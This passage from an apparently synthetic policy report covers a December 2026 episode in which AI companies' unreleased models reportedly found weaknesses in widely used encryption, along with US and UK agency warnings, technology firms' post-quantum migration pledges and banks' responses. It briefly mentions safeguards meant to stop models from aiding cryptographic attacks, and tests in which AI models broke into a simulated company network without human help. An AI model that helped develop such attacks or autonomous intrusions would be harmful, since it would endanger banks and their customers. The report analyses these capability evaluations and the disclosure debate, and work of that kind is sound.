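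The rule in the first row of the table may be more useful. Each bank must identify its important services, set a limit on how long each could be out of action before causing intolerable harm, and be able to stay within those limits in a severe but plausible disruption. A bank might decide, for example, that its customers could manage for one day without making payments. If the PRA regards a sudden failure of encryption as plausible, a bank that would need a month to recover is already breaking the rule.

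Until early December a bank could have argued that such a failure was too far-fetched to plan for. That became harder on 3 December, when the NCSC confirmed a valid discovery affecting algorithms in use. The bank could still quote Whitehouse's remark that there was "no immediate threat", but the rule is about plausible threats, which need not be immediate. Braddick's request for contingency plans was probably an early sign of how the PRA might apply this rule, although she did not describe it that way in the evidence that Business Quarter reported.

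The PRA would normally begin by asking the bank questions. If the answers are poor, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the PRA to order a report from an independent expert, usually at the bank's expense. It can then require the bank to take specific steps, or restrict the bank's business until it does. It can also make the bank hold more capital against operational risk, so neglect costs the bank money even if nothing goes wrong. Fines and public censure generally come last.

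Regulators can fine individuals as well as banks. The PRA and FCA fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022 over its failed move to the new system, and the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 the following year. These fines may make executives more careful, but they came more than four years after the failure, so regulators could not rely on the same process to make a bank act faster before its encryption broke. The case also gives executives a reason to be cautious about moving quickly, because TSB was fined over an upgrade that went wrong.

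Regulators have less direct power over suppliers than over banks. A bank remains responsible for work it outsources, so the PRA can tell the bank to demand better terms or find a different supplier. Since January 2025 regulators have also had rules for critical suppliers to the financial sector, but these apply only to companies the Treasury has designated, and only to the services they provide to financial firms. If a small manufacturer of cash machines is late with its new software, regulators would still have to influence it mainly through the banks that buy from it.

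The chair of Parliament's technology committee called on 4 December for urgent regulation, according to Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that ministers had first intended to publish the plan, the government's strategy for defending the economy against hackers, by the end of 2025. After several delays, officials were aiming for 9 December 2026.

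## The US security agencies' warning and the NIST statement

The American warning that the NCSC echoed on 2 December came in two documents, and a third followed the next day. None of the three was an order to private banks. The first was a joint statement to industry and the public from the National Security Agency (NSA); the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises operators of critical infrastructure such as banks; and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy for the White House. The NSA alone wrote the second, for the people who run classified and military systems. The third came from NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, and was for organisations of every kind.

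### The joint statement

In the joint statement, ONCD, NSA, and CISA wrote that American AI companies had recently "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with those companies, they assessed that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Much of the statement is about American leadership in "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

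A week earlier, the main public evidence for such discoveries had been Aaronson's report from unnamed sources. The agencies confirmed that the discoveries existed but did not name the companies or algorithms.

Read strictly, the US agencies' reassurance rules out a threat that is both immediate and widespread, but not an immediate threat to a few targets. The British government's statement the next day, that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive, rules out both. The agencies may not have intended the difference, since press officers rarely word statements that precisely. Still, a bank that settles payments for much of a country has less reason than a small lender to be reassured by the word "widespread".

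The agencies also relied partly on the judgement of the companies, which knew their discoveries best but had an interest in keeping the public calm. The NSA was well placed to check the companies' statements, since Soghoian says it claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. Outsiders could not check what either the companies or the NSA said.

The agencies listed financial services among the sectors whose leading companies have a "responsibility to provide safe, secure, and resilient services". They promised to work more closely with those companies but announced no deadline or penalty for banks. A bank's head of security can use the statement to persuade directors that the concern is more than rumour, but cannot use it to decide which systems to replace first.

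### The NSA's call to operators of classified and military systems

In its own announcement on 2 December, the NSA (2026) advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, who guard military secrets, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It described the AI companies' discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Otto mistakenly attributed that description to the joint statement, which made it look as though all three agencies had given a strong warning and a reassurance in one document.

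The NSA (2026) had already announced new measures for these systems on 1 October, but it gave quantum computing as the reason. The AI companies' discoveries were new in December.

Part of the urgency came from an ordinary procurement deadline. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from the NSA's approved list, known as CNSA 2.0. Otto pointed out that the announcement came 30 days before that date. Equipment an agency bought in those 30 days with only the old algorithms might stay in service for a decade or more.

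The NSA published detailed guidance with the announcement. *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), a commentary from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the six steps in the guidance. The table applies them to a bank.

| Step in the NSA's guidance | What a bank would do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make a cryptographic inventory | List the algorithms behind its keys, signatures and certificates | Nothing |
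| 2. Configure TLS | Move websites and apps to TLS 1.3 and switch off weaker options | Software that supports the new settings at both ends |
| 3. Set up new certificate authorities | Create issuers that sign with the new algorithms | Hardware security modules that can run them |
| 4. Reissue certificates and re-sign software | Replace the old signatures throughout its systems | The new issuers, and devices that trust them |
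| 5. Update firmware | Replace the built-in software that starts a device | An update from the manufacturer |
| 6. Triage what it cannot fix | Watch old equipment closely and plan its replacement | The inventory |

A bank can change some TLS settings in an afternoon, but the whole list would take months or years, and the fourth step has to come after the third. The R Street Institute found this hard to reconcile with the word "immediately" in the announcement. It also noted that the June executive order and a White House directive already required federal agencies to make inventories, so an agency that needed the NSA's reminder was late.

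### What to remove, what to keep and what to use meanwhile

The NSA wants operators to find and remove several encryption methods that it has not approved for government use. According to Matishak and Martin, some of these are widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them.

Garrett (2026) explains in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so an algorithm missing from the approved list is not necessarily insecure. A bank that finds an unapproved algorithm in its inventory can reasonably prioritize replacing it, but has no reason to treat it as a security breach.

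For equipment that cannot yet run post-quantum algorithms, the guidance suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. It also allows 2,048-bit RSA in certain cases where old equipment needs it. A large quantum computer would break both sizes, so a bank that buys new RSA certificates will have to replace them later. A bank whose supplier promises post-quantum certificates within a year may do better to wait and replace its certificates only once.

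Organisations have benefited from waiting before. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), a post by the Columbia University computer scientist Steve Bellovin, notes that the NSA urged organisations in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it told those that had not yet done so to avoid spending much on the change and to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms. Those that had ignored the 2005 advice therefore avoided a migration. This is a reason not to pay for intermediate steps, but it does little to justify delaying the move to quantum-resistant algorithms now that the new standards exist.

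The guidance does not change the post-quantum standards themselves. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, at their highest strengths, remain the NSA's general-purpose choices, even though Anthropic had published its lattice papers two days before the guidance.

The NSA softened its position on hybrid schemes. The new guidance tells operators who need a hybrid for key agreement how to configure one. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, calls this a commendable reversal of the agency's earlier recommendations. The change helps international banks because the German and French agencies already wanted hybrids. A bank can now use the same design in Frankfurt and New York with less worry that an American customer or auditor will object.

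### How far a private bank should follow the NSA

A private bank does not have to follow any of this guidance, and its secrets differ from the NSA's. "Their threat model is probably not your threat model!" Bellovin wrote on SMBlog. The NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while Bellovin does not much mind who reads an Amazon purchase history by then. Most bank records fall somewhere in between in how long they need to stay secret.

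The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti of Florida Atlantic University made a similar distinction in an interview for Newsweek. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports his view that "harvest now, decrypt later" is a particular concern for information that has to stay confidential for a long time, rather than for short-lived checks such as signing into a bank account. But banks also have to protect live logins against forgery, so preparing only for stolen archives would not be enough.

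The advice on hardware applies to banks almost unchanged. The NSA shared Barker and colleagues' concern about devices whose built-in signature algorithms nobody can update. It told buyers to include post-quantum requirements in their purchases and make sure devices have enough memory and processing power for later algorithms.

Buyers may find few certified post-quantum products. According to the R Street Institute, only 16 had passed the US government's security certification for encryption by September, and the process showed no sign of speeding up. Private banks are generally free to buy uncertified products, but those that insist on certification will compete with federal agencies for the same few suppliers.

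On 4 November the NSA (2026) joined CISA and Australia's cyber security agency in publishing "Post-quantum questions to ask your vendors", a guide that banks can use to judge whether their suppliers are ready for post-quantum encryption. It may be more useful to small banks than the December guidance, since they buy most of their encryption.

### NIST's statement

NIST (2026) published its statement late in the afternoon of 3 December. Soghoian noticed that NIST had not linked to it from its home page or news pages, although the advice was meant for everyone. After assessing the research that Anthropic had reported, NIST was still confident that its post-quantum standards were secure.

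The NIST statement then called for two actions, "with both urgency and care". First, organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their planned migration and prioritise high-risk and critical systems. This is closer to Auer and colleagues' position on where to begin than to FS-ISAC's. Second, NIST and other cryptographers should reconsider how long quantum-vulnerable encryption will remain adequate. According to Soghoian, NIST promised that it would soon publish a "more aggressive" timeline for retiring this encryption.

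NIST had set the existing timeline only five weeks earlier, in a final report on 27 October. NIST would deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. Organisations may still use a deprecated algorithm but accept some risk in doing so. NIST would then disallow the old algorithms altogether after 2035, as EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reported. The 2030 deprecation also applies to the 3,072-bit RSA that the NSA suggests as a stopgap, so even under the October timeline, that stopgap had only about four years before NIST deprecated it.

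NIST had not published the new dates by 6 December. Its timelines apply directly only to federal agencies, but they also affect private banks because suppliers eventually stop supporting algorithms that NIST has retired. A bank that was planning around 2035 should therefore expect to need an earlier date. It can prepare by making sure anything it buys now will work without RSA by 2030, and by negotiating contracts that let it switch sooner.

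The statement left out information that mattered to anyone about to spend money on the new algorithms. NIST expressed confidence after an assessment of research that Anthropic had reported, which Soghoian took to mean the published lattice papers. NIST did not mention the findings that the companies had disclosed privately or say whether RSA, elliptic curves or both were affected.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a statement on 5 December that the private findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. According to ABC News' *Why you don't need to panic about encryption* (2026), the companies' researchers made the findings while testing unreleased models, and the weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". A supplier can usually patch a programming error, but if the problem is in the mathematics, a bank has to change the encryption itself.

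### The confusion that followed

Garrett wrote that by 4 December people had interpreted the NSA's guidance as "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" and "It depends". The agencies were partly responsible for these conflicting interpretations, because they had published a reassurance and a call for immediate action on the same day. The two were meant for different readers, but most people saw both in the same news story.

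The timing made matters worse because Anthropic had just announced a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two algorithms the government was urging everyone to adopt quickly. On 2 December, Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the warning referred to Anthropic's papers. A reader who assumed it did would have wrongly concluded that the government was recommending the same algorithms it was warning about. The NCSC settled the question the next day by confirming that there was a separate discovery.

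Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Geller opened the article by saying the government had claimed that AI models were getting closer to cracking the encryption "that underpins all of modern life". The agencies had written more cautiously of discoveries affecting some cryptography.

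Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, added to the alarm. According to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, he told people on social media "do not ignore this", then retreated to advising them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Shostack considered those guidelines "not very clear" and the newspaper coverage that followed "breathless". Soghoian reports that Prince also said Cloudflare had received a briefing, and that he advised people to assume both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Outsiders could not tell whether this advice reflected what Cloudflare had learned or was just a cautious planning assumption.

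Others tried to guess what the companies had found. Valsorda inferred that a widely used elliptic curve might be affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier named the same curve, citing an unnamed source, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. No agency or company had confirmed any of these guesses by 6 December.

The people who knew the details and could best correct mistakes said little. As Soghoian understands it, they are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the most important event in their field if they speak. Their silence is therefore weak evidence for or against a rumour, because they might keep quiet whether they knew it was true or false.

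### Calls for calm

Rob Joyce, who used to lead the NSA's cybersecurity work, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Joyce described the migration as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency, according to Soghoian. A bank would give a strategic priority a budget, a senior person in charge and a place near the top of next year's plans, while in a tactical emergency it would cancel leave and take systems offline. Joyce knows how the agency writes its warnings, but it is not publicly known whether he had seen the findings.

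Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, told ABC News that there is "no cause for any immediate alarm" because designers build in such large safety margins that encryption can take "some dents" and remain effective. Ian Miers of the University of Maryland compared encryption to a door built to withstand a much stronger kick than anyone is likely to give it.

Suppose the best known attack on an algorithm takes 2¹²⁸ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years to finish it. If somebody finds an attack a million times faster, a cryptographer may fairly call the algorithm broken, because it no longer has the strength its designers promised, but the attack would still take about ten million years.

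This is why an algorithm can be "broken" without putting anyone's savings at risk. The undisclosed findings may not be harmless, however, because a large enough improvement would eliminate the whole margin, and the companies have not published the size of their improvements. Margins also shrink as others improve on a first result. Persichetti told Paoletto that AI might find an improvement that would take human researchers years to find. Persichetti was also "fairly surprised" to see such a warning from the NSA and called it quite rare.

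Joyce and Peikert both argued against panic, but neither argument is a reason to postpone the migration. Geller found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still thought businesses should adopt the new algorithms quickly.

### Warning without details, and the cost of hurrying

People who find a software flaw commonly give its maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. That would not work for encryption, because it has no single maker and nobody could replace it across the world's banks in 90 days. Publishing a method of breaking it would therefore give attackers years to use the method. But if the agencies had said nothing, banks would have kept buying equipment with the old algorithms built in.

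A warning without details avoids both problems. Banks lose less from the missing details than they might expect because, as the R Street Institute observed, the protective steps are the same however urgent the disclosure makes them. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is another reason for an early warning, since other organisations with comparable models might make similar discoveries and tell nobody. The two companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

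The main drawback is that frightened organisations may hurry. Soghoian feared an upgrade as large as the one before 2000, when companies repaired software that could not handle the new date, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed migration costs more and can take important systems down during the work. The R Street Institute distinguished "immediately begin" from "immediately finish", and thought the second "all but assures outages and failures". Smaller institutions would have the most trouble. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that organisations with few resources may lack the money and staff to move as fast as the threat.

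Staff who are replacing encryption have less time for other security work. Valsorda wanted to put the migration ahead of all other cryptographic work, but conceded that flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer might still matter more. JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard all reported cyber-attacks involving outside suppliers in November, and nobody has publicly linked the attacks to weak encryption, according to Paoletto. A bank that stopped fixing ordinary software flaws to migrate a few months sooner would probably be less safe in the meantime.

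Secrecy also puts small banks at a disadvantage. Cloudflare received a briefing, while a regional lender had to rely on press releases and social media. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, which much of the cryptographic community distrusts. The NSA collects foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. Only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. A safe public briefing would have to be vague, but a trusted person could still spare thousands of organisations a difficult week by saying that a rumour is wrong.

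On balance, the agencies were right to warn without publishing the method, but they could have caused less confusion. Banks waited until 3 December for NIST to stand by its standards after Anthropic's papers, and until 5 December for the companies to say that the private findings did not affect those standards either. If the joint statement had included both assurances, nobody would have had to wonder whether the recommended replacement was also in doubt, and attackers would have learned little of use.

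A bank can limit the damage from rushing by sorting the work according to how easily it can undo a mistake. It can start making an inventory, questioning suppliers and approving a budget at once, because none of these can lock out a customer. Administrators can usually reverse a change to a website's TLS settings within minutes if customers start to complain. A new root certificate is much harder to withdraw once millions of phones depend on it, and a faulty firmware update can leave a cash machine unable to start. The bank needs to rehearse certificate and firmware changes and test a way to reverse them, even if that means finishing some months later.

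## Technology companies' pledges to move to post-quantum encryption

Banks reach their customers through other companies' browsers, phones and cloud services, so their migration depends partly on those companies. Late on 2 December, hours after the US agencies' warning, eight technology companies published a two-sentence joint statement that favoured moving faster but set no dates. Within three days, Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI had brought forward the deadlines for their own systems, and Google had announced a browser rule affecting about a quarter of the web's certificates.

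### What the eight companies signed

The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. They backed the US government's guidance that organisations should adopt NIST's post-quantum algorithms and speed up the migration "as soon as possible". They also said they were "working to support organizations and governments in implementing this change", according to the text Anthropic published. They did not describe that support, say who would pay for it or promise anything about their own systems. Robinson (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*, listed SpaceX as a ninth signatory, but Anthropic's text does not include it.

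The statement is not binding, but it helps banks choose algorithms. Two computers can use a new algorithm only if both support it, and these companies make most of the world's browsers and phone software and run its largest cloud services. Their agreement on NIST's algorithms makes it less likely that a bank will install one its customers' phones cannot use. Anthropic signed two days after saying its research had lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which suggests it still thought them much safer than the algorithms they replace.

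### The advice from Cloudflare's chief executive

Matthew Prince of Cloudflare went further than the statement his company had signed, writing on X that the subject of Cloudflare's briefing was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details yet. He called the move to post-quantum standards urgent and thought they might be "more appropriately called post-AI". Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies urge* that some people objected that the government had just ruled out an immediate and widespread threat.

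Prince's advice to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected is sound for planning, because a bank has to replace both anyway. But it doesn't help a bank decide what to replace first, since nearly everything it has to replace uses one or the other. The name "post-AI" is also too generous, since nobody designed the new algorithms specifically to withstand AI mathematicians, and an AI model found a flaw in HAWK, itself a post-quantum scheme.

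### Cloudflare moves its deadline from 2029 to 2027

Cloudflare responded to the warning the next day by moving its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research (Cloudflare, 2026).

Cloudflare (2026) had announced the accelerated 2029 date on 7 April, six months before OpenAI's October release, as part of its preparation for quantum computers. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Fast-Tracks Plans to Defeat Q-Day Threat* reported that Cloudflare would support post-quantum signatures on its connections to customers' servers by mid-2026 and on visitors' connections by mid-2027. Its security products for company networks would follow by early 2028. The company appears to have met the first deadline, since its product status page listed that step as complete in September.

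According to the same page, Cloudflare had post-quantum key agreement working in every product group it listed except its internal network, where it was still upgrading the last services. It had post-quantum signatures only on the links to customers' servers. Nearly all the work left for 2027 is therefore on signatures, which are larger and depend on certificates that other companies' software must accept.

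By early December, 73% of human visitors' connections to Cloudflare's network used a post-quantum method to agree on a key, up from just over 65% in April. This is Cloudflare's best-known figure, but it covers only key agreement. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) pointed out that those connections still relied on older signatures to prove the website's identity. The share also depends on how quickly visitors update their browsers, which Cloudflare cannot control.

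The new deadline covers Cloudflare's own products and infrastructure. If a bank puts its website behind Cloudflare, customers connect to Cloudflare, which connects separately to the bank's server. The bank has to upgrade its own end of that second connection. Cloudflare will also require its critical vendors to protect its data with post-quantum cryptography, and this requirement may reach some suppliers that no regulator has contacted.

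### Chrome's new rule on certificates

Google set the firmest deadline. From 15 March 2027, its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that issue websites' certificates, if they sign with keys on an elliptic curve called P-256. Chrome users who visit a site with an affected certificate after that date will see a full-page warning. Google announced the rule on 3 December in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). It gave "increased urgency" as its reason and did not describe any weakness in the curve.

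P-256 is among the most common types of key on the web. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted 340 certificate authority certificates with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 organisations that Chrome trusts to issue certificates. About 23% of the web's unexpired certificates depend on these 340, close to Chrome's estimate of 25%. Nearly all of those dependent certificates will expire before the deadline, so most website owners will get an acceptable replacement at an ordinary renewal without noticing the change.

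Certificate authorities have more to do, because each needs a chain of certificates without P-256 keys, from the root that browsers trust down to the certificate that signs for websites. Hurst found that some already had one. Amazon's authority, for example, had 35 intermediate certificates on larger curves as well as 27 on P-256. Google's authority, which accounts for about two thirds of the affected certificates, used P-256 for all its elliptic-curve intermediates. Hurst, who founded Google's authority, noted that the work would fall in the weeks when most operations teams avoid changes.

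The rule does not require post-quantum signatures. The replacement authorities will use RSA or a larger elliptic curve, which are also vulnerable to quantum computers, so they will have to change again. A website that skips this intermediate step will lose visitors who use Chrome, but the step is cheap for most sites.

Banks have more to check than most website owners because some mobile apps accept only certificates from one issuer, as a precaution against impostors. If that issuer moves to a new chain before the bank updates its app, the app may reject the bank's own server. The rule also exempts private authorities that an organisation has added to Chrome, so it will not require banks to upgrade the certificates on their internal systems. Google recommends that website operators move their servers' keys off P-256 and adopt a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve method, but Chrome does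 not enforce either recommendation.

No law requires this rule, but it may change more certificates by March than any regulator's letter. Google has said only that it "intends" to stop trusting the keys, and it could postpone the date if too many certificate authorities are late.

### How browsers plan to handle larger signatures

Google and Cloudflare are working on a new kind of certificate for post-quantum signatures, the Merkle Tree Certificate, because putting ML-DSA signatures in ordinary certificates would add a lot of data to every connection. A Merkle tree reduces a long list, in this case of certificates, to one short fingerprint. Software makes a fingerprint of each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats until one is left. The issuer signs a summary of the whole list instead of signing each certificate separately.

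A website then has to prove that its certificate is on the list. For a list of a million certificates, the proof needs about 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, one for each level of the tree, which take 640 bytes. In the mobile login described earlier, the public keys and signatures took 9,884 bytes with ML-DSA. With a Merkle Tree Certificate, the server would send 4,372 bytes: one public key of 1,312 bytes, one signature of 2,420 bytes and the 640-byte proof.

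This saving is possible only if the browser has already received the signed summary separately. Otherwise the website must send a longer version that includes the large signatures. GeekRadar reported that Cloudflare had completed a pilot with Chrome and planned to issue its first free certificates early in 2027. Cloudflare aimed to be ready by the end of March but still needed Chrome's approval before the browser would trust its certificates. According to Google, most other major browsers have announced support, though a bank will have to keep its old certificates for customers with outdated browsers.

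### Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon

Earlier in 2026, Google set a 2029 deadline for its whole migration. *Moving to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), a Google Cloud post from early December, kept that date and warned customers that a complete migration may take years. In August, Google's cloud business published a roadmap with a 2027 deadline for dealing with "harvest now, decrypt later" (Mascellino, 2026, *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*), so that deadline mainly concerns key agreement. Wider goals run through 2028, and *Google Cloud sets 2029 roadmap for quantum-safe shift* (Mitchell, 2026) gives 2029 as the date by which customers need to have tested the new controls.

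In August 2025, Microsoft planned to make early adoption of post-quantum encryption possible by 2029 and to finish the move by 2033. It added ML-KEM and ML-DSA to Windows in late 2025, which allows programmers to use them but does not convert programs that call the old algorithms. If Microsoft keeps its 2033 date, a bank that relies heavily on its software could still be waiting for some of that software to move long after Cloudflare has finished.

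Apple has made the most progress on key agreement. It added post-quantum key agreement to iMessage in 2024 and to its devices' web connections in September 2025. It kept elliptic-curve signatures to authenticate iMessage senders, reasoning that nobody could use a future quantum computer to forge a past conversation. That reasoning is weaker if an attack on these signatures that runs on ordinary computers could arrive without warning.

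Amazon's cloud business began offering ML-KEM in April 2025 for connections to several services that store customers' keys and passwords. Two months later it let customers create ML-DSA signatures with keys it holds for them. A bank that rents these services gets the protection only if its own software also supports the new algorithms.

The table lists the dates by which the companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, with key agreement and signatures shown separately.

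| Company | Key agreement | Signatures | Date for finishing | When it set the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | In nearly all products by September 2026 | On links to customers' servers. First website certificates planned for early 2027 | End of 2027 | 3 December 2026 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | No separate date given | No separate date given | First half of 2027 | 5 December 2026 |
| Google | In Chrome and cloud services, with a 2027 cloud deadline against harvesting | New certificates in Chrome planned for early 2027 | 2029 | Before October 2026 |
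| Microsoft | Available to Windows programs since late 2025 | Available to Windows programs since late 2025 | 2033 | August 2025 |

Only the first two rows contain dates set after OpenAI's October release. Google's and Microsoft's dates are part of their preparation for quantum computers, so their signatures on the joint statement are not evidence that they have sped up their whole migration because of AI. Two days before announcing its faster schedule, Cloudflare published *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), a response to Anthropic's lattice papers, so the new schedule doesn't reflect new doubts about the replacement algorithms.

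### The statement of 5 December

OpenAI and Anthropic waited until 5 December to comment jointly on the findings they had given the government. The companies said only that they had made the discoveries in "recent months" and that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). The findings were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The post-quantum standards use different mathematical principles, so they don't share the weaknesses.

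The two companies also made a commitment that was not in the eight-company statement. They are bringing forward the migration of their own systems "from several years out to the first half of 2027" and will finish their critical systems earlier. They did not publish a list of those systems or say how outsiders could confirm that they had finished. Both companies are young and have no cash machines or forty-year-old payment programs, so their fast schedule is a poor guide to what a bank could manage.

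The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Keeping the methods secret has an obvious justification, but withholding the dates is harder for outsiders to assess. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", which nobody can check without knowing when they found them. The dates would also show how long the government knew before it warned everyone else. There may still be a good reason to withhold them, since a rival could use a date to work out which model made the discovery and so how much capability the work required.

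Finally, both companies are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards will cover internal models as well as those they sell, which matters because unreleased models found the weaknesses. The companies did not explain how the safeguards will work. Strict safeguards could also block people trying to strengthen encryption, because a designer testing a new scheme may ask the same mathematical question as a thief trying to break into a bank. The phrase "widely used" may leave room for testing candidates such as HAWK, where finding a flaw early kept people from adopting the scheme.

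### Who should pay for the repair

An obvious objection is that the companies whose models found the weaknesses are now advising everyone else to pay for the repair, and neither joint statement offers any money. The Boston Consulting Group estimates that a faster schedule could cost banks alone as much as $25 billion, which they would have to spend without knowing what is wrong with their current encryption. Paoletto reported that the work will fall on government agencies, financial institutions and technology companies rather than individuals, but customers and taxpayers will presumably cover much of the cost.

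Some of the companies could also make money from the transition. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services, and a small bank that cannot upgrade its own systems may decide to rent theirs. Some evidence suggests that this is not the reason for their advice. Google's browser rule creates more work for Google's own certificate authority than for any other, and Cloudflare plans to give its first new certificates away. Adkins (2026) also pointed out in *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* that Google had been promoting the transition since 2015, long before anyone expected an AI model to find such weaknesses.

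Anthropic and OpenAI answer that they did not create the weaknesses they found, which have always been in the mathematics. Testing models before release tells the companies what the models can do and gives defenders time to act. Cryptographers have always learned which systems to trust by trying to break them. The companies add that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They do not mention the pause in that work that the NSA had reportedly requested.

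This is a good defence of looking for the weaknesses and reporting them. Banks would have had to replace RSA and elliptic curves anyway because of quantum computers, so the discoveries added only the cost of hurrying.

It is a less complete answer to the question of who should pay for the rushed move to new encryption. Reporting a weakness doesn't oblige a company to pay for the replacement, but AI companies also build and sell tools that may help other people find weaknesses. Their safeguards reduce that risk only for their own models. Still, charging whoever reports a weakness would be unwise, because the next company to find one would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

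Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey said that advances in AI mathematics could expose further vulnerabilities or help find better protection, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears mount* (2026). The companies could easily contribute by publishing their models' failed attacks, as CIRG had asked, but they did not promise this in either statement.

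## What banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency companies said they did

In the first week of December 2026, HSBC, Britain's largest bank, assigned its entire technology staff to cyber defence for the rest of the year. News reports linked the decision to the warnings about encryption, but the published part of the instruction doesn't mention encryption. Many of the other measures and complaints banks made public that autumn also concerned cyber security in general.

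### HSBC's instruction to its technology staff

Stuart Riley, HSBC's group chief information officer, wrote in an internal memo seen by Sky News that the bank was "redirecting all technology effort for the remainder of the year" to improve its cyber-resilience. The bank's operating committee had agreed to suspend non-mandatory technology changes, according to *HSBC Puts Entire Tech Workforce on Cyber Defence Duty* (Quinn, 2026). EconoTimes reported in *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026) that Riley said no specific event or incident had prompted the decision.

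Both articles mention threats to cryptography only as background. "Cyber-resilience" covers fixing software flaws, detecting intruders and restoring systems after an attack, and can include replacing encryption. In the published remarks, Riley does not say how many staff work on encryption, list any systems or give a date for finishing a migration.

Another warning that week probably had more to do with it. The NCSC told organisations to review their security urgently because AI models had become much better at hacking. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the NCSC, advanced models broke into a heavily protected simulated company network without human help. The NCSC thought models that anyone can download might be able to do the same during 2027. Four weeks of extra work on software flaws and monitoring could make a real difference to that threat. A bank would need far longer to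 replace its encryption, although it could make a good start on an inventory in that time.

HSBC's freeze on non-mandatory changes could slow the migration, because replacing an algorithm is a system change and no law requires a British bank to do it by a particular date. A strict reading of "non-mandatory" would put this work on hold until January, though HSBC may well have exempted it. Many large banks already limit system changes in late December, when payments are busiest, so the freeze postponed less work than the headlines suggested.

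HSBC had tested post-quantum cryptography in 2024, but only on one small product. The trial covered transfers of tokenised gold (digital tokens that represent gold held in a vault).

### Lloyds, LGT and the payment networks

Charlie Nunn, the chief executive of Lloyds Banking Group, told Reuters that the bank had not identified any immediate security concerns from recent advances in AI-assisted mathematics, Quinn reported. This is consistent with HSBC's position, since a bank can worry about hackers without being alarmed by the mathematics. Nunn's statement is weak evidence about the undisclosed findings, because it is not publicly known whether anyone had briefed Lloyds on them.

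Other executives, at several British and European banks, told the Financial Times anonymously that the recent warnings meant they would have to speed up their upgrades. Some expected to need several months just to understand the threat and decide how to respond, which is plausible for banks that don't yet have a complete cryptographic inventory.

*Banks Face Multibillion-Dollar Cyber Overhaul* (Quinn, 2026) reports that senior bank executives and UK Finance, the banks' trade body, attended the Systemic Resilience Council's meeting on 2 December. The published accounts of the meeting include no commitment from any bank.

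In September, three weeks before OpenAI's release, LGT, a private bank owned by Liechtenstein's princely family, was working on encryption itself through a live pilot in its online banking service. Gayton (2026), in *LGT advances post-quantum migration with banking pilot*, reported that the pilot tested hybrid key exchange and checked that it worked with other systems without disrupting customers. LGT described the pilot at an event run by DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, so neither company was likely to dwell on problems.

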